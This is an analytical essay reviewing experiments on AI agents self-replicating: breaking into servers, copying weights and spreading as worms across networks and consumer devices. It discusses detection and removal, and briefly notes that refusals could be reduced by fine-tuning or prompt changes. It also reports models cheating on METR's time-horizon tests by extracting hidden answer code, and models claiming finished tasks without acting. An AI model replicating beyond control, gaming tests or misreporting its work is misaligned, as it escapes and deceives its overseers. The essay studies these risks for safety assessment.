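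The Fudan researchers anticipated some of this. They consider acquiring resources and replicating to be separate abilities, and they set out to test replication. They add that people increasingly let agents manage servers, so an agent may already have access to other machines or come across login details in a file. Unlike a computer virus, an agent also has to install a language model and get it running. The agents had to find the right script, notice what was missing and repair what went wrong, rather than simply run a finished program.

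The researchers also made the task harder for one model, Qwen2.5-72B. In separate tests, they removed basic software tools from the second container, occupied the network ports the agent needed, or left too little disk space. They observed successes under these conditions but gave no success rates, so the results don't show how much harder the changes made the task.

Although the task was easy, it is still useful for comparing model sizes because 11 systems completed it and 21 didn't. The 14-billion-parameter models were large enough for this task, but there is no reason to expect them to be large enough on a defended network.

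A second objection is that the agents replicated because they were told to. The researchers accept this and say they gave the instruction on purpose, to keep control of the experiment and to imitate a person with bad intentions. None of the agents in the December trials refused. Telling every model to replicate is the right design for comparing ability. The researchers also report a case without a direct instruction to copy, which raises separate questions about the agents' tendency to replicate.

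OpenAI reported that o1 failed its main replication-related tasks, although o1 ranked well above the Fudan models on public leaderboards. The Fudan researchers think earlier evaluations did not bring out the models' full abilities, and they credit the more detailed planning prompts in their own. The tasks also differed, so nobody can say how much the prompts contributed. Either way, the choice of task and scaffold apparently mattered more than the difference in general capability between o1 and a 14-billion-parameter model. It is therefore risky to attribute differences in success rates between laboratories to compute.

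The researchers have no comparable answer to the complaint about few trials. They argue in the December paper that success rates of 50% or more reduce the role of chance. This is reasonable as evidence that the models can replicate, since one genuine success is enough to show that, but it does not help rank the models, which the claim about scale requires. The larger study's 320 trials together contain much more information than any single pair of models, and a regression on training compute with a separate baseline for each model family would make better use of them.

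### A benchmark that rewards speed

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard benchmark for replication. Eight models were given five tasks: copying the agent's own code or program file, starting a new process, keeping a process running after the original had finished, scheduling an automatic restart, and copying the code into a neighbouring container. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts (65%).

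None of the tasks involves moving a model's weights, and the containers had only about one gigabyte of disk space by default. The tasks therefore test only components of self-replication, even though the benchmark uses that term for what it measures.

The results do not follow general capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 completed all five tasks, Grok 4 completed three, and GPT-5 and three Claude models completed two each. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.76 overall on the benchmark, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.58.

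The formula explains most of this. For each task, it multiplies success by factors for speed, low detectability and other qualities, then reduces the result for resource use. A model loses half its score if it takes exactly the expected time, and five-sixths if it uses its full allowance of all five resources (processor, graphics processor, network, disk and memory). The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so one or two very low ones pull it down sharply. Failed tasks can earn partial credit, which is how Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place after completing two of the five tasks.

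Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash have identical scores to two decimal places, as do Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which is odd because the score depends on measured time and resource use. Each model also seems to have had one attempt per task. Seven of the eight models are proprietary, with no published figures for size or training compute, so SOCK's results cannot establish whether compute helps. They do suggest that a ranking of models by "replication skill" can depend heavily on whether the testers reward success or efficiency.

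### Gaining access to 300 servers

An agent that has no permission to use a second machine must first break into one. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), several of whom co-wrote the earlier Fudan studies, tested this step separately in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. They ran 19 open-weight and proprietary models against 300 isolated test servers. Each server had one program with a publicly known security flaw and one or three programs without known flaws. The agents received standard security tools and the server's address, but no information about what was running there. They had three attempts per server and succeeded if at least one attempt gave them control of it.

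The success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Among the 14 models with a LiveBench score, that score correlated with success at 0.886 on the simpler servers and 0.830 on the more complex ones. Both correlations are higher than the 0.694 in the replication study, perhaps because every model succeeded on some servers, so the success rates did not cluster at zero.

The best-of-three rule makes the models look more reliable than they are. If a model gets into 69.3% of servers at least once in three attempts, as few as 23% of its individual attempts may have succeeded. The 300 servers also contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers. A model that can exploit a particular flaw will tend to succeed on several of the ten, so the servers are not 300 independent tests.

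Size explains little among the Qwen and Llama models. The counts below combine the results for the simpler and the more complex servers.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Servers entered, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 71 billion | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 33 billion | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 235 billion | 70 |

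Qwen3-32B got into twice as many servers as Qwen2.5-72B, with less than half the parameters, and as many as Qwen3-235B, which has seven times its parameters. These results are stronger evidence against an effect of model size than against an effect of training compute. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5-72B, its training run would have taken about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the older model's. Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would have needed less training compute than Qwen3-32B on the same amount of text.

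Release date fits the results better at the bottom of the ranking, where the three models released in 2024 came last. All the others were released in 2025. But the fit is only rough, since MiniMax M2.1, released in December 2025, did much worse than several models that were months older. The spread of release dates probably also inflates the correlation with LiveBench, which is the problem Epoch AI warned about.

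More training compute would not have fixed every failure either. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to the limits of the tools, some of which could not identify the program on the server, and to flaws for which the toolkit had no ready-made exploit. They attribute another 42% to models using the tools badly, which a more capable model might avoid. The tools could also make up for gaps in a model's knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because the toolkit already covered it.

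Qwen2.5-72B was tested in both kinds of experiment. It copied itself in nine of ten trials when it could use the machine freely, but got into only 34 of the 300 servers, even with three attempts at each. For a model of that generation, installing a copy was much easier than gaining access to a server.

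## Replication test scores of successive frontier models

An agent built on a closed model cannot copy its own weights, but testers can still check whether the model has the skills needed to replicate, for example by giving it a stand-in set of weights to move and run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, has published scores from such tests for models released since early 2023. The scores rose steeply, as did training compute and nearly everything else that could make a model better at these tasks.

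### What RepliBench tests

The scores come from AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark that appeared in April 2025. Its designers adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work backwards from an unwanted event to everything that must happen first. They concluded that an agent replicating across the internet would need to do four things:

1. Obtain its own weights from wherever its developer keeps them.
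2. Obtain resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies.
3. Replicate onto compute, by deploying itself on new systems.
4. Persist there, keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods.

The benchmark divides these domains into 20 task families with 86 tasks, though AISI's summary gives 86 in one place and 65 in another. In one family, the agent signs up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, called recursive replication, it must install model weights and an agent program on a network of machines, and the copy must then be able to do the same. All tasks run in a sealed-off environment, with outside services simulated where possible.

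AISI reported the results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts scores about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the paper, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 at the hardest settings.

Models did best at obtaining computing power. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but all failed a simple bank-style identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic defences around the weights and to set up agents that would keep running. Bengio and colleagues show a similar pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o, with high scores for obtaining compute and mixed scores elsewhere.

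In the Fudan tests, Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in nine of ten trials, but the agents only had to make one copy on a machine they could already use. That is much easier than making copies that go on to copy themselves.

### What a failure or a pass proves

AISI argues that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate. A developer could use such failures as evidence that a model is safe to release. AISI does not claim that passing every component test proves a model can replicate. The model might still fail to put the steps together, or someone might notice the attempt partway through.

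The argument from failure depends on the components being necessary, because failing one rules out only the routes that require it. For instance, passing the identity check is necessary for access to the traditional financial system, but the models could already handle cryptocurrency. An agent that breaks into other people's machines, as in the Palisade study, does not need money, and no one has to extract the weights of an open-weight model.

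It also depends on models failing only when they are unable to do the task. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. All of these appear as failures in the scores. Kinniment and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2023 by editing out refusals.

Even a real weakness may not last long. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since its tests. If they did, progress in image generation would have removed one obstacle to replication, and that progress has little to do with the compute used to make the agent a better programmer.

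*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats RepliBench as weak evidence against autonomous replication and the Fudan study as weak evidence for it. Under the paper's rules, one weak study on each side gives a rating of "speculative", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The rating makes the two studies look more contradictory than they are, since a model can pass an easy test of the whole replication sequence and fail harder tests of its parts. The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the rating does not reflect the trend that AISI published four months later.

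### From under 5% to over 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, covering all four domains. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results.

The 60% is an average over single attempts, so it can't be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 15 out of 20 families, where one success in ten attempts was enough for credit. The average is also weak evidence of whether a model can complete the whole sequence. A model that always succeeded on seven of the eleven evaluations and never on the other four would average 64%, but it could never replicate if any of those four was indispensable.

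AISI's breakdown by domain suggests a milder version of this problem. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were still strongest at obtaining compute and money, and still struggled to replicate onto machines and keep their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

The rise is too big to be noise. With only eleven evaluations, a standard deviation of 40 percentage points in a model's scores would give its average a standard error of about 12 points. That would make it hard to rank two models at 55% and 65%, but 5% and 60% would still be clearly different. AISI also tested later versions of some older models, which would make the rise look smaller than it was. However, the nine evaluations it left out could have shown a different trend.

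In the same report, the institute describes self-replication as models copying themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". Its tests give the agents tasks to complete, so the scores measure ability. At the time, the institute had no evidence of models replicating or sandbagging spontaneously.

### Newer measurements

As of late October 2026, AISI's website listed no post from after December 2025 with a title about self-replication. The closest was a March 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the isolated environments they run in. That skill would help a model obtain its weights, but the benchmark covers a small part of the self-replication sequence.

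Replication has also become less important in at least one company's safety policy. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 it turned replication into a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, which gives it less reason to publish replication scores.

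OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies three new models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity rating is relevant because an agent may have to break into machines to replicate. But the rating does not indicate whether these models would score 60% or 90% on AISI's tasks.

Measurements of general autonomy have run into a different difficulty. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three OpenAI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

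| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable for judging the model, but it means the conclusion isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

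### Comparing the scores with training compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶. Frontier training compute therefore grew about 25-fold in 28 months, or roughly fourfold a year. These are outside estimates because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute.

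Suppose GPT-4 was AISI's best model from early 2023 and Grok 4 was one of the two that passed 60%. A rise from 5% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by about 28. If compute were the only cause, each tenfold increase in compute would have multiplied the odds by about 11. The invented example earlier used a factor of three for a single step.

But AISI does not name its models, and the result depends heavily on which ones they were. If one of the two best models took only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same calculation would imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 4,500, which is too large an effect to attribute to compute alone. A training figure that low is realistic because the newest model is not always the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI, for example, thinks OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Extending the comparison to the closed models of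 2026 would require a replication score and a compute estimate for the same model.

The main problem is that compute rose together with other causes, and naming the models would not solve it. AISI attributes general progress to better algorithms, more and better data, and more training compute, with further gains from scaffolds and step-by-step reasoning. Developers also spent more over the same years, which paid for more of all of these.

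A simple model shows why the scores can't separate them. Let p be the number of percentage points a model gains from each tenfold increase in training compute, and q the number it gains each year from everything else. If compute quadruples every year, which is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, then:

annual rise in score = 0.6p + q

AISI's scores rose by about 55 points in a little over two years, or roughly 24 points a year. That rate is equally consistent with p = 40 and q = 0 (compute explains the whole rise), p = 20 and q = 12, and p = 0 and q = 24 (compute explains none of it). Adding more models would not help distinguish these cases if training compute kept growing at the same steady pace. Doing so requires models that depart from the trend, such as recent models trained with little compute.

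Scores that rise over the same period can correlate even if neither skill contributes to the other. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, models scored 40% below experts in 2022 and 60% above them in 2025. These scores would correlate strongly with replication scores, although knowing biology does not help a model install software on a server.

There is good reason to think q is not zero. In late 2024, the best available scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the strongest model with only a basic scaffold. Separately, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its cybersecurity tests and gained nearly 10 percentage points with the same underlying model. These tasks overlap with replication, though the gains on replication may not be the same size. Luo and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-32B with the older Qwen2.5-72B also suggests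 that q is not zero, since the newer model did much better with probably about the same training compute.

AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the limit on how much inference compute an agent can use during a test changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. AISI did not run its replication tests at the maximum limit, so the scores may understate what the models could do. If newer models make better use of long attempts, the scores would also understate the improvement from one model to the next.

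### Comparisons that would separate the causes

AISI has already run the right kind of experiment on a different skill, persuasion. It gave open-source models of different sizes the same fine-tuning, which was necessary to separate the effect of scale from that of fine-tuning, and measured how much each model changed people's political attitudes. Larger models were more persuasive. But fine-tuning aimed specifically at persuasion increased persuasiveness more than scale did, and smaller models with that training could rival much larger ones.

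The same approach would work for replication, and it could include scaffolds and inference compute:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Models of several sizes from one family | Data per model, fine-tuning, scaffold, test budget | Training compute |
| Models from different years with equal training compute | Training compute, scaffold, test budget | Data and training methods |
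| One model with and without fine-tuning on server work | Pre-training, scaffold, test budget | Fine-tuning |
| A 2023 model and a 2025 model, each with old and new scaffolds | The two models, test budget | Scaffolds, and whether newer models gain more from them |
| One model with several token limits | Model and scaffold | Inference compute |

The first comparison tests only one way of spending compute, because larger models in a family usually have more parameters but similar amounts of training text. Researchers could also test versions that a developer saved at different points in one training run, which are the same size but were trained on different amounts of text. Those versions tend to do worse than models whose training was meant to end at that point, because developers usually reduce the learning rate (how far each update changes the parameters) towards the end of a run. A fair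 test would need a few complete runs of different lengths.

An easier first step would be for AISI to publish each model's scores by name. It has tested enough models that some probably depart from the general trend in compute, and outsiders could compare their scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates. AISI omits the names of models and companies because it wants to show broad trends, not rank developers.

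## Experiments in which models copy themselves across networks

RepliBench scores the parts of replication separately, and the Fudan agents received login details for the second machine. In 2026, three teams tested whether agents could spread to other machines and set up working copies there in a single run. These results are better evidence of the ability to replicate than the earlier ones, but all three test networks were easier to spread through than a well-defended real network.

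### Breaking in and installing a model

The Palisade study from May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used two containers on a server with GPUs. The agent worked from one container and had to copy the model and its scaffold to the other, which ran a web application with a single planted security flaw. The researchers recorded eight milestones. The first four led to full control of the target, and the rest were finding the model's files, copying them over, starting the model and getting an answer from it. The researchers did more than 1,000 runs across 22 versions of the prompt.

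The closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of themselves, so their results measure skill at installing a model, not self-replication in the strict sense. To copy itself, Claude Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights off its developer's servers, which these experiments didn't test.

| Model | Release | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
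| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it considerably raises the success rates of models that refuse often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only four of 40 runs.

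The older Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, gained full control of the target in every run in which they did not refuse, but they often failed at later steps. Opus 4 copied the weights across in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 did so in 32 of 37, but only six of its copies ever answered a request. Nearly all the improvement up to Opus 4.6 came from better skill at moving large files and getting a model server to work, which are ordinary system administration tasks. This fits the argument that replication skill improves as a by-product of training models for paying customers.

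The improvement is harder to attribute to training compute. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the odds of success rose about 70-fold in nine months. If Anthropic's training compute grew at the frontier's usual rate of about fourfold a year, compute alone could explain this rise only if each tenfold increase multiplied the odds by more than 10,000. Changes in data, fine-tuning or training methods almost certainly caused much of the improvement.

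### Why the smaller Qwen model did better

The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 33% of runs, compared with 19% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, another open-weight model with more than four times as many parameters. At first sight, this contradicts the claim that training compute helps.

But the larger model uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. By the formula C = 6ND, Qwen3.6-27B took about 2.7 times as much training compute per token. If Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, the model with more training compute had the higher success rate. The result is evidence against the idea that models with more parameters replicate better, but not against the idea that more compute helps. Qwen3.6-27B also belongs to a newer generation and ran in a different scaffold, and the difference between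 the two success rates is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.16).

Palisade's milestone counts suggest another explanation. The open-weight agents worked in pairs so that neither would run out of context, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The first agent broke in and then had to start a second one to do the copying.

| Model | Active parameters | Full control of the target | Second agent started | Working copy |
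|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 9 of 25 runs | Not given | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 30 of 47 | 15 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 25 of 31 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 28 of 48 | 27 | 16 |

The 122-billion-parameter model gained control slightly more often than the 27-billion one, in 64% of runs against 58%. Once the second agent was running, their success rates were nearly equal, at 60% and 59%. The gap in overall success came from the handover, which the larger model completed in 15 of 30 cases and the smaller one in 27 of 28. If the larger model had handed over as reliably as the smaller one, with everything else unchanged, it would have succeeded in about 37% of runs. Because the handover was a feature of this set-up and the two models used different scaffolds, the overall rates are a poor guide to which model is better at replicating.

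The two Qwen3.6 models make a fairer comparison because they share a generation, a scaffold and a type of graphics processor. The 27-billion-parameter model uses nine times as many parameters per token as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and it succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 13%. If both were trained on the same amount of text, this implies that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6. The weakest reading of "driver" is useful only with an estimate like this, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 (no effect) to about 13.

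The newer of the two 35-billion-parameter models gained control of the target in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for the older one, and produced working copies in 13%, compared with none. Only the first difference is statistically significant. Because the models are the same size, something other than training compute made the newer one better at breaking in, unless Alibaba trained it on far more text.

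### Copies that make further copies

Palisade also tested whether a copy could attack a new machine. After a successful run, it saved the state of the compromised machine, started the copied model there, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third.

The copies gained control of the second and third targets in 94% and 96% of runs, far more often than the original did with the first, so the decline from 19% does not mean that they were worse. Most of the failures came later, in handing over to the second agent and moving the files. The model also refused in 327 of 421 runs against the third target, so only about 1% of all attempts produced a working copy. A person who wanted to spread such a worm could reduce the refusals by fine-tuning the model or changing the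 prompt.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a rented machine in Canada and received a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed its own weights there and started a copy, which did the same to a machine in Finland. The next copy reached a machine in India. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes. A single run proves that an unaided chain is possible but doesn't establish a success rate. The researchers had also arranged for each machine to find the next target under the same name, so no copy had to search for one.

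### A worm in a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested how a worm spread on a larger and more varied network. The team, from the University of Toronto and partner institutions, built 33 virtual machines to imitate a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. It started with no information about the other machines and operated without human help for seven days in each of 15 runs.

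On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The paper reports the first share as 73.8%, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified, not by the number of machines. The longest line of copies reached seven generations.

The Toronto worm copied itself to about 88% of the machines it controlled, compared with 57% for Qwen3.6-27B in the Palisade tests, where the other open-weight models did worse. But the worm often had much less to copy. A machine without a graphics processor received only the agent program, which then sent its requests to a model on another infected machine. Only machines with a graphics processor received the model. Copies without model weights would not count as self-replication under most definitions, but they can keep attacking new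 targets as long as they can reach a model elsewhere. The worm also began with access to graphics processors outside the network, which simulated machines it had already infected.

The study is relevant to the compute question mainly because of its scaffold. Guan and colleagues suspected that small models do badly at hacking because they lack knowledge, and that their reasoning is already good enough. Their scaffold divided the attack into phases, checked that the agent had finished each phase before moving on, kept notes, and provided tools for routine operations that small models often get wrong. It also supplied advice relevant to the current target. With this help, and without fine-tuning, the model exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its training data ended, so more pre-training on older text could not have supplied the information about them.

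So a good scaffold can partly make up for a small training run. To measure how much, researchers would need to run the same model in a plain scaffold and a stronger model in this scaffold.

Time also helped the worm spread, because attempts often failed but active copies kept returning to difficult machines until something worked. The worm grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, equivalent to doubling every 1.6 days. Growth would be slower on a real network, because Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one exploitable flaw and installed no active defences. They also chose not to add features that would hide the worm, so their results don't show how well it could avoid detection.

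The agent rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, without being instructed to. The researchers had put the containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not change them.

### Television boxes and an emulated network

Anthropic's experiments, which Zhou and Freeman published on 12 October 2026, were about cheap consumer devices instead of company servers. These devices are numerous and often badly secured, but a useful model barely fits on them. The researchers tested whether a model could run on such devices, whether it could do the set-up itself, and whether an agent could spread from device to device. They tested each ability separately, and no single model did all three.

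The first test used Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers divided the model among 15 Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. Each box held two of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a task of a million tokens would take about a month. The model uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token, and a model that used all 26 billion would have been even slower.

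In the set-up test, Qwen3.5-9B got inference working on eight of nine types of hardware, including Macs, small Nvidia Jetson boards and specialised data-centre processors from Google and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The model did better when earlier copies left it notes. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and later ones between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026). Nobody had trained the model further between generations, so in this case a few pages of text improved a replication skill with almost no extra compute.

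The spreading test used eight cloud machines that emulated Android devices. The agent started on one of them, with instructions to spread to the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. With five trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 28% to 99%. No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

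GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, however. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine. Zhou and Freeman worry about this kind of worm because it would have no central point to shut down, but in their test it depended on a central server to spread. They also let the agent enter each machine without a login. They acknowledge that the result is therefore an upper bound on real-world success, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

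Only a 744-billion-parameter model finished this test, although Qwen3.6-27B had copied its own weights across three machines in the Palisade study five months earlier. The Palisade task was easier because each target had a data-centre graphics processor that suited the model, and each agent had to deal with only one target. Small models could therefore already replicate if they reached the right kind of server, and Zhou and Freeman ask when they will be able to do it without one.

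### The forecast for the end of 2026

The forecast compares the smallest model that can complete the whole sequence with the largest model that the target devices can run. The smallest capable model is currently far too big for those devices. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from how quickly small open-weight models have improved. If that rate continues, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that spread with their own weights might follow soon after.

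The forecast depends on developers getting more skill out of small models, not on ever larger training runs. If it comes true, it will be evidence that replication doesn't require a model as big as GLM-5.2. It would not show that a little training compute is enough, because a small model can be trained for a long time.

A model that matched GLM-5.2's ability would not spread as fast on slower hardware, because GLM-5.2 showed that ability while running on a proper server. A 26-billion-parameter model that matched it would still need several television boxes per copy and would plan its next attack at less than one token per second. According to Centrum.cz, setting up inference alone took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller of two models and 71 to 150 hours for the larger.

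Outside experts mostly dispute the scenario's date or details rather than its overall direction. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said he would have predicted the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech said in the same article that he expects self-replicating models to appear but considers their form and consequences an open question. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University cautioned against treating the scenario as a prediction, in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

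Giving the same eight-machine task to the small models available at the end of the year would check the forecast directly. A harder and more informative test would run the model on the television boxes while it spreads and require it to install its own weights instead of Llama's.

### Planted flaws

Several security experts doubt that these results would carry over to real networks. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the Palisade test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The Palisade researchers largely agree. Their targets had no web application firewalls or intrusion detection, and every target stored login details where a successful intruder could find them.

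Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made a similar complaint about the Anthropic tests. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the researchers launched the agents, told them to spread and removed the need for a login, and that the tests still did not demonstrate what the headline suggested. He is right about the headline, but the agents' instructions matter only for questions about propensity.

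Missing logins also occur on real devices. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes. Some boxes of this kind left the factory with an interface that let outsiders connect without proper authentication. The planted flaws are therefore a serious objection to treating the Palisade and Toronto results as forecasts for a well-run company, but a weaker one for cheap household devices. An agent would still have to find the vulnerable devices among many others, and none of the three studies tested that on the open internet.

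Bailey objects that Anthropic has shown little that is new. The Mirai botnet of 2016 already spread to routers and cameras with different processors, though people had to adapt the malware to each type. An AI agent could take over that work, which he expects to change the economics of attacks rather than the kinds of attack. The set-up test is relevant because adapting to eight types of hardware is the sort of work people did for Mirai.

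### Network traffic

O'Reilly also argues that an intruder who sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be easy to notice. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Even if the transfer took the full hour, it would average 33 megabytes per second.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* replies that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. This is a reasonable answer for a data centre. In an ordinary office, a transfer of this size would be unusual, and the median for all intrusions is not a good estimate of how long it would take to detect such a conspicuous one.

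The television boxes avoid most of this problem. At half a byte per parameter, the 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 gigabytes. Split across 15 boxes, that is less than one gigabyte each, no more than a film, and few households monitor their network traffic. The Toronto worm reduced traffic by sending weights only to machines that could run the model.

### Scarce hardware and removal

Palisade's researchers expect that finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The television boxes show that devices with too little memory can share a model, which partly answers this objection, but they supply little computing power. Anthropic estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies, which corresponds to two million devices at 15 per copy. The fleet's combined computing power would equal at most about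 40 Nvidia H100 processors, according to Centrum.cz. At the rental prices in the Palisade paper, 40 H100s cost $100 to $160 an hour.

A criminal with a modest budget could therefore get the same computing power without hijacking two million devices. The fleet would be more useful to a system with no money, or to someone who wanted copies that were hard to switch off. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post. He has a point about raw computing power, but his criticism is weaker against the claim that the copies would be hard to remove.

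Removal has worked against botnets before. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers with Mirai infections, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If a constant fraction of the remaining infections disappeared each day, half would be gone after about four days with quarantine and about seven days without notification. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days, so the worm might grow or shrink depending on how quickly providers acted.

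Splitting a model across many devices makes removal easier. If each box independently had a half-life of about four days, a group of 15 would lose its first box after an average of nine hours. At the slower removal rate without notification, it would lose one after about 17 hours. Without spare boxes to take over the missing layers, the copy would stop working long before it could finish setting up another copy. A model that fits on a single box would avoid this problem, but it would have to be far smaller than any that has completed the sequence so far.

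## Gains that do not come from larger training runs

Zhou and Freeman's forecast assumes that developers will keep getting more skill out of small models without much larger training runs. They have done something similar for years. By one central estimate, slightly more than half of the recent rise in leading models' general capability would have happened even if training compute had stopped growing. That estimate is very uncertain and comes from general benchmarks, not replication tests.

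### How fast the compute requirement falls

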